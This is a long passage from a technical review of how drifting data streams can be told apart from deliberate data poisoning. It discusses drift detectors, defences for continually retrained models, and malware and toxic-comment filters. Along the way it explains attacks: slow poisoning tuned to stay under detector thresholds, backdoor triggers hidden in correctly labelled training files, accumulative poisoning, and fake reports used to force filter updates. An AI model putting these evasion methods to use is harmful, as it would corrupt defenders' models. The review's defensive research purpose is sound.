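The tables don't seem to show the share of accuracy that survived, either. On the protein stream, which has two classes, ECDD scored 0.17 against false concepts. If it had kept 17% of its original accuracy, it would have been right at most 17% of the time on average, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Korycki and Krawczyk do report that the rival detectors ended up below random guessing, but so large a fall from so few false records is hard to believe. Their average ranks also don't match their own figures. For random flips, ECDD's average rank should be about 5.2, but they give 4.12. They published a two-page correction in 2024, *Correction*, which may be relevant to some of these points.

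The table shows their scores averaged over the 12 streams, following their interpretation that higher is better. Among the rivals, EDDM had the lowest average and WSTD the highest. Given the problems with the measure, the figures are better evidence of which detector did best than of how much accuracy it preserved.

| Poisoning | Records with labels | EDDM | WSTD | Robust Boltzmann machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
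| Random flips | All | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| False concepts | All | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Random flips | 5–30% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| False concepts | 5–30% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams in all four conditions. False concepts hurt every detector more than random flips did, even though the attacker supplied far fewer records than were randomly flipped. As in the majority-vote example and the tests on preference data, the choice of records mattered more than their number.

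The rows with few labels are closer to a real platform, where most records never receive a checked label. All the detectors scored lower on these rows, but the gap between the new detector and WSTD stayed roughly the same, perhaps because a trend fitted over many batches can tolerate missing labels.

Korycki and Krawczyk also switched off the two protective changes to see what each contributed. These scores average the tests with full and sparse labels.

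| Version of the Boltzmann machine | Random flips | False concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Robust gradient only | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Gates only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Without protection, the network did little better than the older detectors, so its advantage comes mainly from resisting odd records and not from being a neural network. The robust gradient helped more against scattered errors, and the gates helped more against coherent ones. An operator might be able to get a clue to the cause by running both versions and comparing their performance, though Korycki and Krawczyk did not try this.

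### Whether it can name the cause

They measured the classifier's accuracy and RLR, which is calculated from that accuracy, but never scored the detector on telling real drift from false drift. They do not report how many alarms coincided with real changes or with false ones, how long the detector took to detect a real change, or how many honest records the gates shut out.

High accuracy shows indirectly that the detector let some real changes through, because a classifier that ignored every change would have done badly on streams with lasting drift. But the experiments did not include a classifier with no drift detector, or one that updated less often. Either might have done well against false concepts of 250 records, because such a concept fills at most ten mini-batches and then disappears.

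The real drifts in these streams presumably lasted much longer than the attacks. If so, the length of a change was an almost perfect guide to its cause, and a detector could succeed by reacting slowly. This would be useful outside the laboratory if attacks there were also short.

### Small attacks and growing drift

Korycki and Krawczyk explicitly assume that real drift will become increasingly present as the stream goes on, while attacks may be periodic and usually make up a small part of the data. The spammers' campaigns against Gmail partly fit this description of attacks, since they came in waves, but the waves may not have been small.

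Honest behaviour often breaks the assumption. Suppose a bank fails, and for two days it sends its customers genuine emails that look like the scams a spam filter has learned to block. Several hundred subscribers mark them "not spam". These labels are sudden, few and consistent, and they stop when interest in the bank's failure fades. By the standard of the experiments they form a false concept, but a filter that resisted them would hide important messages from the bank's customers. A scammer could also send imitations of the emails on the same day and have fake users mark them "not spam".

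Short-lived events, such as changes in the weather, also affected the electricity prices in Gama and colleagues' test. Korycki and Krawczyk themselves mention the early COVID-19 pandemic, when new data were scarce and every confirmed case was valuable. A method that discounts small amounts of unfamiliar data would have discounted those cases.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, looked for leaks in a water network by comparing pressure readings from two consecutive periods. With periods of one day, the detector flagged the harmless change in water use that recurs every weekend. It mainly flagged the leak, which was a lasting change, when the periods were one week long and each contained a weekend.

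Hinder and colleagues prove that a detector comparing two adjacent windows of equal length misses any change that repeats exactly once per window, because both windows then contain the same mixture of data. In one test with windows of 100 records, the data kept switching between two patterns. In most of the 500 runs, the lowest p-value in the whole stream was between 0.27 and 0.39, far from significant. An operator can use this blind spot to make the detector ignore weekends, and an attacker who knows the window length could use it to avoid detection. Combining detectors with different windows reduces the problem. A detector with a fixed reference window of 150 records caught the same change in all or nearly all runs.

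Slow poisoning campaigns break the assumption that gradual change is real drift, because the false pattern also grows gradually. Suppose a detector compares each week with the week before and raises an alarm if the share of disputed labels differs by more than five percentage points. An attacker who adds one point a week would move the share by 30 points in 30 weeks without triggering an alarm. ADWIN would probably detect the change, because it compares longer stretches of the past. But it would then discard the older records from before the campaign and keep the attacker's.

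The Boltzmann machine has a similar weakness. It trains on every mini-batch, so it gradually learns to treat the false pattern as normal. Korycki and Krawczyk did not test this kind of attack.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) gives some idea of how gradual a change must be to escape detection. In four simulated environments, including running robots, the share of gradual changes that detectors caught jumped from about 0% to about 100% as the changes became stronger. This happened with all three families of detector, but the threshold depended on the detector's settings and on how noisy the environment was. An attacker who stayed below the threshold would almost never be detected. The threshold is probably higher on a platform with careless users, because their honest errors add noise, so a patient attacker could make stronger changes there without being detected.

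A detector that resists short attacks still has some value, because it forces the attacker to keep fake users active for months. This costs the attacker more and gives the operator more labels with which to judge each account.

### Later work

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. Years later, *ADAPT* (2025), which trains malware detectors partly on their own predictions as malware changes, suggested that such methods may offer some resistance to random label noise but still called defence against targeted poisoning "an open challenge". Some newer drift detectors that use reconstruction error also respond only to changes that persist, according to *An EWMA Based Adaptive Thresholding Concept* (2026), but a slow poisoning campaign would persist too.

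Recent security research has started to treat the drift detector itself as a target, as Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) do in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested the drift detector EDDM on poisoned network data and found that few of EDDM's alarms coincided with the poisoning. *Advanced behavioral malware detection* describes a 2026 malware system that lists attacks as a separate type of drift, but its alarm goes off when two out of three measures of the size of a change pass their thresholds, whatever caused the change.

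## Models that are retrained continually on new records

A drift detector determines when a model should be retrained, but the operator still has to decide how far to trust the new records. The operator can check each label against a model trained on earlier labels, compare the current model with an older copy, or accept every record and limit how much malicious ones can change the model. These methods handle records that arrive after training has begun, unlike PDR, which updated its estimates of which records were suspect within a single training run on fixed data.

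### A label checker that retrains itself

Zhao, Birke and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Robustness of On-line Learning Models on Highly Noisy Data*, describe a system called RAD. It has two models, a label checker and a classifier, and starts from a trusted sample of 6,000 records. New records arrive in batches of 300 or 600, some with wrong labels. Like the SafetyMix record filter, RAD keeps only the records whose labels match the label checker's predictions. After each batch, it retrains both models on all the records it has kept so far.

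RAD runs both models on each new case. If they disagree, it multiplies each model's confidence by its latest test accuracy and uses the answer with the higher product. That accuracy is measured on another 6,000 correctly labelled records, so an operator would need a second trusted sample.

The main tests used network traffic from a smart thermostat, with ten kinds of attack to identify, and records of how computing tasks ended on a Google cluster. All the wrong labels were random. The table shows the final accuracy.

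| Method | Thermostat, 30% wrong labels | Thermostat, 40% | Cluster, 30% | Cluster, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 98.1% | 97.5% | 81.5% | 74.9% |
| Label checker never updated | 97.8% | 97.2% | 83.6% | 83.3% |
| RAD | 99.0% | 99.0% | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| Perfect removal of wrong labels | 99.4% | 99.3% | 87.9% | 87.6% |

The ten-point gain on the cluster data at 40% noise is less impressive given that the label checker's neural network scored 83.4% when trained alone on all the data. About 78% of the tasks finished normally, so a model that always predicted this outcome would also do fairly well. The gain over a checker that is never updated is hard to interpret too, because the system with that checker used only one model for its final answers.

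RAD did best under extreme noise. With up to 90% of labels wrong, training on everything reduced accuracy to 52% on the thermostat data and 20% on the cluster data, while RAD lost at most about five points.

A rough calculation shows how this is possible. The thermostat data has 11 classes, including normal traffic. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new labels are wrong, and the checker classifies 90% of records correctly and keeps only those whose labels match its classification. It keeps about 90 of the 100 correctly labelled records. It also misclassifies about 90 of the wrongly labelled ones, but with ten wrong classes possible, its mistake matches the wrong label only about nine times. About 91% of the records it keeps are therefore correctly labelled.

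An attacker who chose wrong labels that the checker would wrongly accept could get all 90 of them past it, and half the kept records would then be wrong. Zhao and colleagues mention malicious labels as a reason for building RAD, but they did not test a targeted attack.

RAD also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, so it treats a real change in users' opinions as a rise in labelling errors. Suppose subscribers start to regard a weekly newsletter as spam. The checker has learned that the newsletter is not spam, so it discards their new labels and retrains on the few that still agree with the old answer.

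One variant also runs the classifier on rejected records. If both models predict the same label and it differs from the user's, the variant replaces the user's label with the predicted one. This raised accuracy slightly, but in the newsletter example it could replace labels that reflect new opinions with labels that reflect old ones.

Another variant asks an expert about the records that neither model accepts, and it reached 90.8% on the cluster data at both noise levels. When the expert could check at most 20% of each batch, it reached 90.0% at 30% noise, compared with 87.8% when the same number of checks went to randomly chosen records. An expert who knew about a real change could recognise it.

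The only test with a deliberate shift also relied on an expert. The task was to recognise celebrities, and the share of men in the photographs fell from 90% in the first batch to 45% in later ones. Accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 70.0% when every label was correct and 37.1% with no selection. But every face kept the same name throughout, so this was only virtual drift, in which the inputs change but their correct labels do not.

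### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An attacker can also spread the poisoning across many updates so that no single update looks suspicious. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes an attack in which a series of small changes makes a model unusually sensitive to one later batch. The model's accuracy then collapses in a single update when it trains on that batch.

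Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, look for such poison by giving each new record to both the current model and an older copy. They call the difference between the two outputs the memorisation discrepancy:

discrepancy = sum over classes of [old probability × log(old probability ÷ current probability)].

Suppose the old model gives a picture a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog. The discrepancy is 0.15 if the current model gives 90% and 10%, and 0.58 if it gives 20% and 80%. The attacker tailors each poisoned picture to the current model, so the alteration affects the old model differently.

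With one type of network, when the old copy was four training passes behind, the average was 0.73 for poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.43 for clean ones. At 20 passes, the averages were 1.58 and 0.47. But with another network, VGG-11, poisoned pictures had the lower average at five of the six gaps tested up to 24 passes, and they clearly stood out only with older copies.

The defence alters suspicious pictures instead of deleting them. It changes each one in small steps to make the picture's label more plausible under the model, and stops once the discrepancy falls below a threshold. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, starting from 86.3%.

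| Defence | Only clean data | After gradual poisoning | After the final batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Limit the size of each update | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Alter every picture | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Alter pictures with a high discrepancy | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

Selecting which pictures to alter helped mainly when there was no attack. Under attack, it was only about two points better than the other defences, and on two other datasets all three defences were within two points of each other.

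The selection was also imprecise. Clean pictures met the condition for alteration 28% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In another test, a medium threshold missed 37.5% of the poisoned pictures. A lower threshold missed 12.5%, but accuracy fell from 83.7% to 80.8%.

The attacks in the main tests were short. With a defence in place, the gradual phase lasted three to nine batches of 100 pictures. Zhu and colleagues also ran a 500-step test in federated learning, where they used the discrepancy to decide which updates to limit. Final accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 79.0% when they limited all updates and 69.2% with no defence.

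An attacker who knows about the measure can try to keep the discrepancy low, but this weakens the attack. On an undefended model, the strictest version of this constraint cut the damage done by the final batch from 30 percentage points to 5.

The measure ignores labels, which is a more basic limitation when users supply them. It gives two copies of a photograph the same score even if one is labelled correctly and the other incorrectly, so it cannot distinguish an honest label from a hostile one on the same input, a task it was not designed for.

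The method also needs a fairly stable source of data. Even clean images score higher as the model learns. In one run on CIFAR-10, their average score rose from 0.29 to 0.78 in 11 batches, while the planned threshold rose only from 0.52 to 0.72.

A real change in users would raise the scores further. Suppose the old model gave the newsletter a 10% chance of being spam, and the current model has correctly learned to give it 80%. The discrepancy is 1.15, so the newsletter looks like poison because the model has adapted. Zhu and colleagues found that scores for poison were more sensitive to the age of the old copy than scores for unfamiliar pictures of house numbers. But those pictures were a fixed set, not a change that the model was gradually learning.

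### A guarantee that needs no diagnosis

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, do not try to identify hostile records. They calculate the most harm that such records could do on average over a long period, even if the attacker sees every update and adjusts to it. Their model of the incoming data is

distribution of the next record = ε × (attacker's choice) + (1 − ε) × (honest distribution).

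As in Kearns and Li's result, each record has a fixed probability ε (epsilon) of being hostile, and the attacker chooses what the hostile records contain.

The simplest case is estimating an average. After each record, the learner calculates

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × new record,

where η is now the learning rate, not the noise rate. Suppose honest ratings average three stars with a standard deviation of one, and 5% of ratings are hostile. If the attacker always gives five stars, the estimate settles around 3.1, as in the earlier example of a seller promoting a film, and collecting more ratings does not correct it.

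An attacker who can see the estimate can do more damage by giving five stars when it is above three and one star when it is below. Let m be the typical error (the square root of the average squared error). Once the process has settled down, m must satisfy

m² ≤ (1 − η)²m² + 2η(1 − η) × 0.05 × 2 × m + η² × (0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 2²).

The first term is what remains of the old error. The second is the most the attacker can add by pushing in the same direction with 5% of the ratings and a maximum distance of two stars. The third comes from the scatter of individual ratings. Solving for the largest possible m gives a simple version of the guarantee.

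| Learning rate | Typical error with no attacker | Largest typical error with the attacker | Ratings needed to follow half of an honest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 stars | 0.30 stars | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 stars | 0.14 stars | 69 |

A lower learning rate reduces the maximum possible damage, but never below 0.1 stars (5% of two stars). It also makes the estimate respond more slowly to honest users' ratings.

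This approach has no false positives because it doesn't label any user an attacker, but its guarantee fails if the attacker creates enough fake users to push the hostile share above ε. The guarantee also measures error as distance from the honest users' average, so a mistake that honest users share does not count as error.

The guarantee assumes that the honest distribution never changes. If honest opinion moves from three stars to four, the estimate shifts with it at the speed given in the last column, but the guarantee for the old distribution no longer applies. The method treats a real change like any other run of ratings and does not flag it.

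Bose and colleagues tested their defence on estimating an average in 20 dimensions. The defence added random noise to each update, and they used ten simulated distributions to choose the amount and direction. On 50 new distributions, their plots show a much lower error than with no defence. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, in which adding noise can only raise the limit on the error, so the best amount would be zero. Noise that averages zero adds scatter without pulling the estimate back towards the truth. The program they tested may differ from the printed method.

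They also tested simple linear classifiers on pairs of image classes, such as handwritten ones and sevens, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They chose the settings using other pairs. Three kinds of attack always did less damage than the calculated limit, as they should if the limit is valid, but a stronger attack might come closer to it.

In another test, a reward model learned to score chatbot answers for helpfulness and correctness, and badly chosen settings left it vulnerable. ServiceNow, one of the research groups, says in its summary *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* that the framework can protect reward models. But the reward model in the test was linear, and Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

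### One poisoned task

In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks, often without keeping the data from earlier ones. An attacker who supplies a small part of the total data may therefore supply most of what the model sees at one stage.

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, tested an attack by someone with access to one task and no knowledge of the model. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, then blurred every training picture of one class in the third task and left all the labels correct. The table shows the final accuracy on normal pictures.

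| Training | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together, clean | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| All tasks together, poisoned | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% |
| One task at a time, clean | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| One task at a time, poisoned | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% |

The damage stayed within the poisoned task when the model learned all the tasks together, but when it learned them one at a time, accuracy also fell by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones. Storing 2,000 pictures from previous tasks largely prevented this spread, but the stored pictures from earlier tasks were clean by design.

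The attacker had to control most of the task, since blurring 80% of the pictures in the affected classes did much less damage than blurring all of them. Honest users could still supply the same data, for example if a new group of customers had poor cameras. Their blurred photographs would be correctly labelled, and the operator would want the model to learn from them if future photographs would also be blurred.

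The proposed detector measures how much each task changes the network's internal responses. It sets its threshold from an early task assumed to be clean, and undoes the training on any later task that exceeds it. With the best of five threshold rules, it caught 85% of tasks with every class blurred and 70% of those with half the classes blurred. It wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. These percentages fit a test with 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, although Pawlak and colleagues give the poisoned share as 8%.

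If 1% of tasks were poisoned, then in every 1,000 tasks the detector would catch about seven of the ten half-blurred ones and wrongly reject about 22 clean ones. Rejecting a task discards everything the model learned from it, including what it learned from honest users. The detector relies on honest tasks changing the network by similar amounts, so a task that reflects a large change in users may look poisoned.

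*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) considers a harder setting in which every task contains some poison. Pawlak and colleagues' detector would then have no clean task to set its threshold from.

Hu and Duan (2026) prove in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* that no method that works by restricting how far each task can move the model can guarantee that the model converges on the right answer if an attacker can push a fixed share of all tasks in a consistent direction. This is because the poison can look statistically identical to a legitimate change.

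Hu and Duan show that convergence is possible if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however long training continues, or poisons many tasks with errors that average zero and are limited in size. Even when attacks are rare, a large update could come from either a poisoned task or an honest one correcting earlier damage. They therefore compare the last two updates in a way that removes the influence of earlier tasks.

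### How much to forget

All these methods depend on how long past records influence the model. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses this influence in a detector that keeps an average of past records. The detector accepts a new record if the record lies within a fixed distance of that average. The attacker sends records just inside this boundary to move the average towards something the detector would normally reject.

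If the detector keeps every record, a hostile record moves the average by about 1/n of the radius, where n is the number of records in memory. Because these steps shrink as n grows, the number of hostile records needed grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to move the average. If the memory has a fixed size, each hostile record moves the average by the same amount, and the number needed grows only in proportion to the distance.

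The table shows how many hostile records an attacker would need, starting from 1,000 honest ones and assuming that no more honest records arrive.

| Distance to move the average | Detector remembers everything | Memory fixed at 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

The same inertia also slows the detector's adjustment to changes in honest behaviour. Suppose honest behaviour shifts by less than one radius after 100,000 records. A detector that averages all past records needs another 100,000 to move its average halfway to the new behaviour. A detector with a fixed memory of 1,000, in which each new record replaces a little of the old average, needs about 700.

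Continual learning involves a similar trade-off. When Pawlak and colleagues constrained a model more strongly to preserve what it had learned, the damage to later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4 percentage points, but the damage to earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1 points, perhaps because the model had retained more knowledge of those tasks that could be lost.

A short memory is much safer when honest records keep arriving during the attack. If 5% of new records are hostile, the average stops moving after about 5% of a radius, because the honest records pull it back as strongly as the hostile ones push it away. If half are hostile, it stops after one radius.

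This protection works only while the detector keeps learning from honest records. As the average moves, the detector may start rejecting some of them, and the rejected records no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also consider a limit on false positives, which restricts how far an attacker can move the average without being noticed. But a sudden change in the honest records would also cause many rejections.

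## Recent tests in which behaviour changes and labels are unreliable

Many of the tests described so far used a fixed set of records or simulated changes. Malware and abusive language allow a more realistic test because they change over time, partly as the people who produce them try to evade filters. Three studies from 2026 use such data, and a fourth uses recorded network traffic. Only one of the four uses comments from the public, and none uses ratings or reports from users.

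### Whether drift alarms point to poison

If poisoned data sets off a drift detector, the alarm might show the operator where to look. *Online AutoML* examines this using five types of classifier that learned to sort traffic from internet-connected devices as it arrived. The researchers altered up to 100% of the training records, in some runs by giving them wrong labels and in others by keeping the labels and randomly shifting each measurement by up to 10% of its range. They describe both as attacks, although the random label flips could equally pass for label noise.

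They then measured "drift-poison overlap", the number of drift alarms that fell on an altered record. The alarms came from EDDM, which monitors the spacing between a classifier's errors. In the label-flipping runs, no alarm fell on a flipped record. When they shifted the measurements in 40% of the records, EDDM raised 24 alarms for one classifier, one of which fell on an altered record. Five other runs had one to three alarms each, and in each run one alarm fell on an altered record.

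An overlap this low is odd. If 24 alarms fell at random on data in which 40% of the records were altered, about ten should fall on altered records, and one or none would do so only about once in 12,000 tries. When the researchers flipped every training label, any alarm on a training record had to fall on an altered one, yet none did. The alarms therefore probably came from test records, which nobody had altered.

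The published scores support this explanation. Several classifiers had an accuracy of 94.2% and a precision of 88.8%, the scores a classifier would get by always choosing the more common of two classes. EDDM raised exactly 13 alarms for these classifiers, with or without an attack, and 10 for those that always chose the rarer class. A classifier that never changes its answer makes an error wherever the other class appears, so these alarms reflect the order of the test records and contain no information about poisoning.

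Exact overlap between alarms and altered records would be a poor measure. These detectors react to errors that build up over many records (about 100 in the spam-filter example), so the record that sets off the alarm may be unaltered. Counting the altered records in the period before each alarm would be more informative.

The study's defence, which added a second, altered copy of each training record, was also risky to use on clean data. With no attack, it cut one classifier's accuracy from 93.6% to 11.2%. With every label flipped, it raised the same classifier's accuracy from 5.5% to 90.6%, probably because flipping a wrong label in a two-class task makes it right.

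### Poisoning a classifier and its drift detector

Security companies can also use drift detectors to decide which files an analyst should inspect. The detector ranks new files by how much they differ from the training data, and the analyst checks those at the top. Malware then escapes notice only if the classifier labels it harmless and the detector ranks it below the files the analyst checks.

Yang and colleagues tested poisoning against both parts, using Windows and Android software. The models trained on files collected up to September or December 2019, and the new files came from two months later, so the drift was real. In each test, the analyst could inspect 500 new files, out of 6,212 for Windows or 4,103 for Android. Only 406 of the new Android files were malware, so at least 94 of the 500 Android files inspected were harmless.

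The poisoned records were harmless programs with correct labels and a hidden trigger. In tests of the classifier alone, adding 100 poisoned files to a Windows training set of about 22,000 led it to accept between 87% and 100% of malware carrying the trigger, depending on the trigger's design. With 1,000 poisoned files, it accepted between 91% and 100%. On Android software, the rate was above 99% with anywhere from 500 to 4,000 poisoned files.

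Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful against the classifier and detector together. This happened with detectors that used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the file from them. To reconstruct many similar poisoned files, the network has to give them different numbers, but there is limited room near the centre of the harmless class. It therefore moves files with the trigger further out, where they look more unusual.

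In one Windows test, when the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance between triggered malware and that centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33, and the malware's anomaly score roughly doubled. With a larger autoencoder, the same increase slightly reduced the distance, from 0.63 to 0.59, so an operator cannot rely on a large attack being easy to detect.

Yang and colleagues added only poisoned records to the training data, to isolate the effect of poison. The experiment does not show how the models would behave if they trained on both poison and honest new software. It also contained no label noise, and the detector ranked files only by how unusual they were, so the analyst had to find out why.

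### Updating a filter for abusive comments

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied a filter for toxic comments, the only one of the four systems to use text from the public. In one test, the filter trained on earlier comments from Civil Comments, a collection from news sites, and then classified 6,500 comments from 2017. In the other, it moved from one collection of online comments to DynaHate, a set of examples that people wrote to fool a hate-speech classifier.

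The system takes seven measurements of each new batch and updates the filter if any crosses its threshold. The table shows four of these measurements.

| Measurement | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in wording | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Rise in comments attacking someone's identity | 0.5 points | 3.3 points | Not available |
| Rise in the filter's uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
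| Rise in toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | 0.5 points | 1.2 points | 13.1 points |

Xin and colleagues conclude that a general measure of wording can miss changes that matter for safety. This is plausible for Civil Comments, where the wording changed little but attacks on people's identity became more common. But the result depends on the wording alarm's threshold of 0.30, which may be too high, because the alarm did not go off even when the filter moved to a completely different collection.

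Other thresholds may be too low. If two batches of 6,500 comments came from an unchanged source, and the filter missed toxic comments at its original rate, the second batch would by chance cross the threshold for missed comments about one time in eight. Using seven measurements makes a false alarm more likely. Xin and colleagues do not report how often the system would update when nothing had changed.

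Each update used 800 recent comments, chosen mainly because the filter was likely to get them wrong. On Civil Comments, updating the filter raised the share of toxic comments it caught from 84.5% to 87.8%. The published figures imply that the filter flagged about 21% of harmless comments both before and after the update.

On DynaHate, the share of toxic comments caught rose from 71.1% to 85.2%, but the share of harmless comments flagged as toxic also rose, from about 63% to 71%. Accuracy was still only 60.1%, compared with about 55% for calling every comment toxic.

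The comparison with 800 randomly chosen comments, half of them toxic, is less reliable. On Civil Comments, random selection appears to both catch and miss fewer toxic comments, which is impossible on the same test set. The figures would fit a test set where a third of the comments were toxic instead of half. The DynaHate figures have a similar discrepancy.

Xin and colleagues treated all the labels as correct, including those on any hostile comments, and left adversarial behaviour to future work.

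This matters because the system's method of choosing comments would select a disproportionate share of wrong labels. Suppose half of all comments are toxic, the filter classifies 85% of each kind correctly, and honest people mislabel 5% at random. Among the comments labelled toxic that the filter classifies as harmless, about 23% of the labels are wrong. The SafetyMix record filter deletes records whose labels disagree with the model, whereas DriftGuard selects such records. DriftGuard's approach helps when the model is out of date and the labels are reliable, but with labels from the public it would also favour mislabelled and poisoned comments.

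Attackers could also trigger an update with false labels. If the operator treated user reports as correct labels, falsely reporting 33 harmless comments as toxic in a batch of 6,500 would be enough to cross the threshold for missed toxic comments.

### Label noise while malware changes

Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, tested the effect of wrong labels under real drift. They first trained a malware detector on files from an initial period, only some of which were labelled. In each later month, the detector selected a limited number of new files for an analyst to label and trained on them. The researchers reversed between 10% and 80% of the labels to simulate noise.

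The detector ranked each month's files from most to least suspicious. Its monthly score is the area under the precision-recall curve for that ranking, which is close to the average precision used in the label audits. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of files that are malware.

The overall score, called area under time (AUT), averages these monthly scores:

AUT = average, over each pair of consecutive months, of (first month's score + second month's score) / 2.

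If a detector scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in three consecutive months, the averages for adjacent months are 0.85 and 0.70, so its AUT is 0.775. A single AUT can hide a decline, since a detector that scored 0.775 every month would have the same AUT.

The table gives AUT for malware in the later months, with 5% of the earlier data labelled. APIGraph contains Android apps from 2012 to 2018, and BODMAS contains about a year of Windows malware. The correct-label columns show results when the detector retrained on corrected labels after a delay.

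| Labels reversed | APIGraph, wrong labels | APIGraph, correct after 1 month | APIGraph, correct after 11 months | BODMAS, wrong labels | BODMAS, correct after 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

About 10% of the APIGraph files are malware, so a score of 0.08 is slightly worse than random. The score on BODMAS fell much less, which Amalapuram and colleagues attribute to its more stable data and perhaps its shorter timespan. The fall also looks smaller because 43% of the BODMAS files are malware, so a random ranking would score about 0.43.

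The upper half of the noise range looks more like deliberate mislabelling than carelessness, because someone who labelled files at random would still get half of them right. An 80% error rate is closer to the behaviour of the SafetyMix trolls who deliberately flipped most of their labels. Correct labels repaired the damage at every noise level, and the operator did not need to know why the original labels were wrong.

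Amalapuram and colleagues assumed that the delayed labels were perfect. They did not test a version that waited but still received noisy labels, so the benefit of waiting is hard to separate from the benefit of correction. They explicitly excluded adversarial attacks.

Wrong labels can also come from the model itself. *ADAPT* describes "self-poisoning", in which a model trains on its own predictions and reinforces its mistakes, with no attacker involved. This made the performance of DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, drop suddenly and severely when researchers tested it with a realistic proportion of malware. In a test by Amalapuram and colleagues on another Android collection, AUT was about 0.40 when the detector labelled new files itself and 0.86 when an analyst did. An operator who saw such a collapse might suspect poisoning, so it is worth checking where the labels came from before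 looking for fake users.

### No complete test among the four

The table compares the four studies on the features needed to test whether a system can tell honest errors from poison while behaviour changes.

| Study | Data from users | Real drift | Label noise | Deliberate poison | Score for telling noise from poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Online AutoML* | No | Not established | Random flips, described as an attack | Random alterations only | No |
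| Yang and colleagues | No ratings or reports | Yes | No | Yes, with correct labels | No |
| Amalapuram and colleagues | No ratings or reports | Yes | Simulated | No | No |
| Xin and colleagues | Public comments | Yes, on Civil Comments | Not added | No | No |

None of the four tests combines real drift, label noise, deliberate poison and a score for how well a detector tells noise from poison. Drift-poison overlap only compares alarms with altered records, so a detector could have perfect overlap and still be unable to tell a careless label from a deliberately poisoned one.

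A complete test could use labels from a platform's users, collected during a real change in their behaviour. The researchers would need to know which honest labels were wrong, add poisoned records from known fake users, and report separately how many honest and poisoned records the system removed.

### What delayed correct labels can settle

*ADAPT* explains that correct malware labels often arrive late because automated analysis has long queues and human analysts are scarce. Many companies also rely on services that combine the verdicts of several antivirus programs, and those verdicts can take weeks or months to settle.

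When correct labels arrive, they can show whether an apparent change was real. In the bank failure example, an operator who later confirmed that the bank had sent the emails would know that the sudden run of "not spam" labels was right, and the filter could then learn from them.

They can also correct suspicion of honest users caused by drift. In the earlier example, a user's labels disagreed with an outdated reference eight times out of ten, and after the drift the probability that the user was an attacker was 2.5%. If correct labels show that only two of the ten were wrong, that probability falls to about one in 400,000. If all eight were wrong, it returns to 97.6%.

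The operator would need to check 12,270 labels, because about 1,227 of the 10,000 users in that example had exactly eight apparent errors. Amalapuram and colleagues give a rate of 80 files a day for a typical malware analyst. At that rate, the checking would take one person about 150 days, though emails are probably quicker to judge. The attacker may have abandoned the accounts by then, and the model may have been making bad decisions throughout.

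Knowing the correct label does not reveal why someone chose the wrong one. If a scammer sent emails imitating a bank's, both the scammer's fake accounts and deceived customers might mark them "not spam". Learning later that the emails were fraudulent would show that all those labels were wrong, but not which came from the scammer and which from the victims.

The operator should compare each label with the rules that applied when the user gave it. If a site changes its definition of spam in June, judging January's labels by the new rules would make careful users look unreliable.

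Waiting for correct labels would not expose the poison used by Yang and colleagues either, because its labels were right from the start.

Many ratings can never be checked against a correct label. An operator can ask someone to rate a film again, but a different answer could mean that the first rating was careless or dishonest, or that the person has changed their mind.
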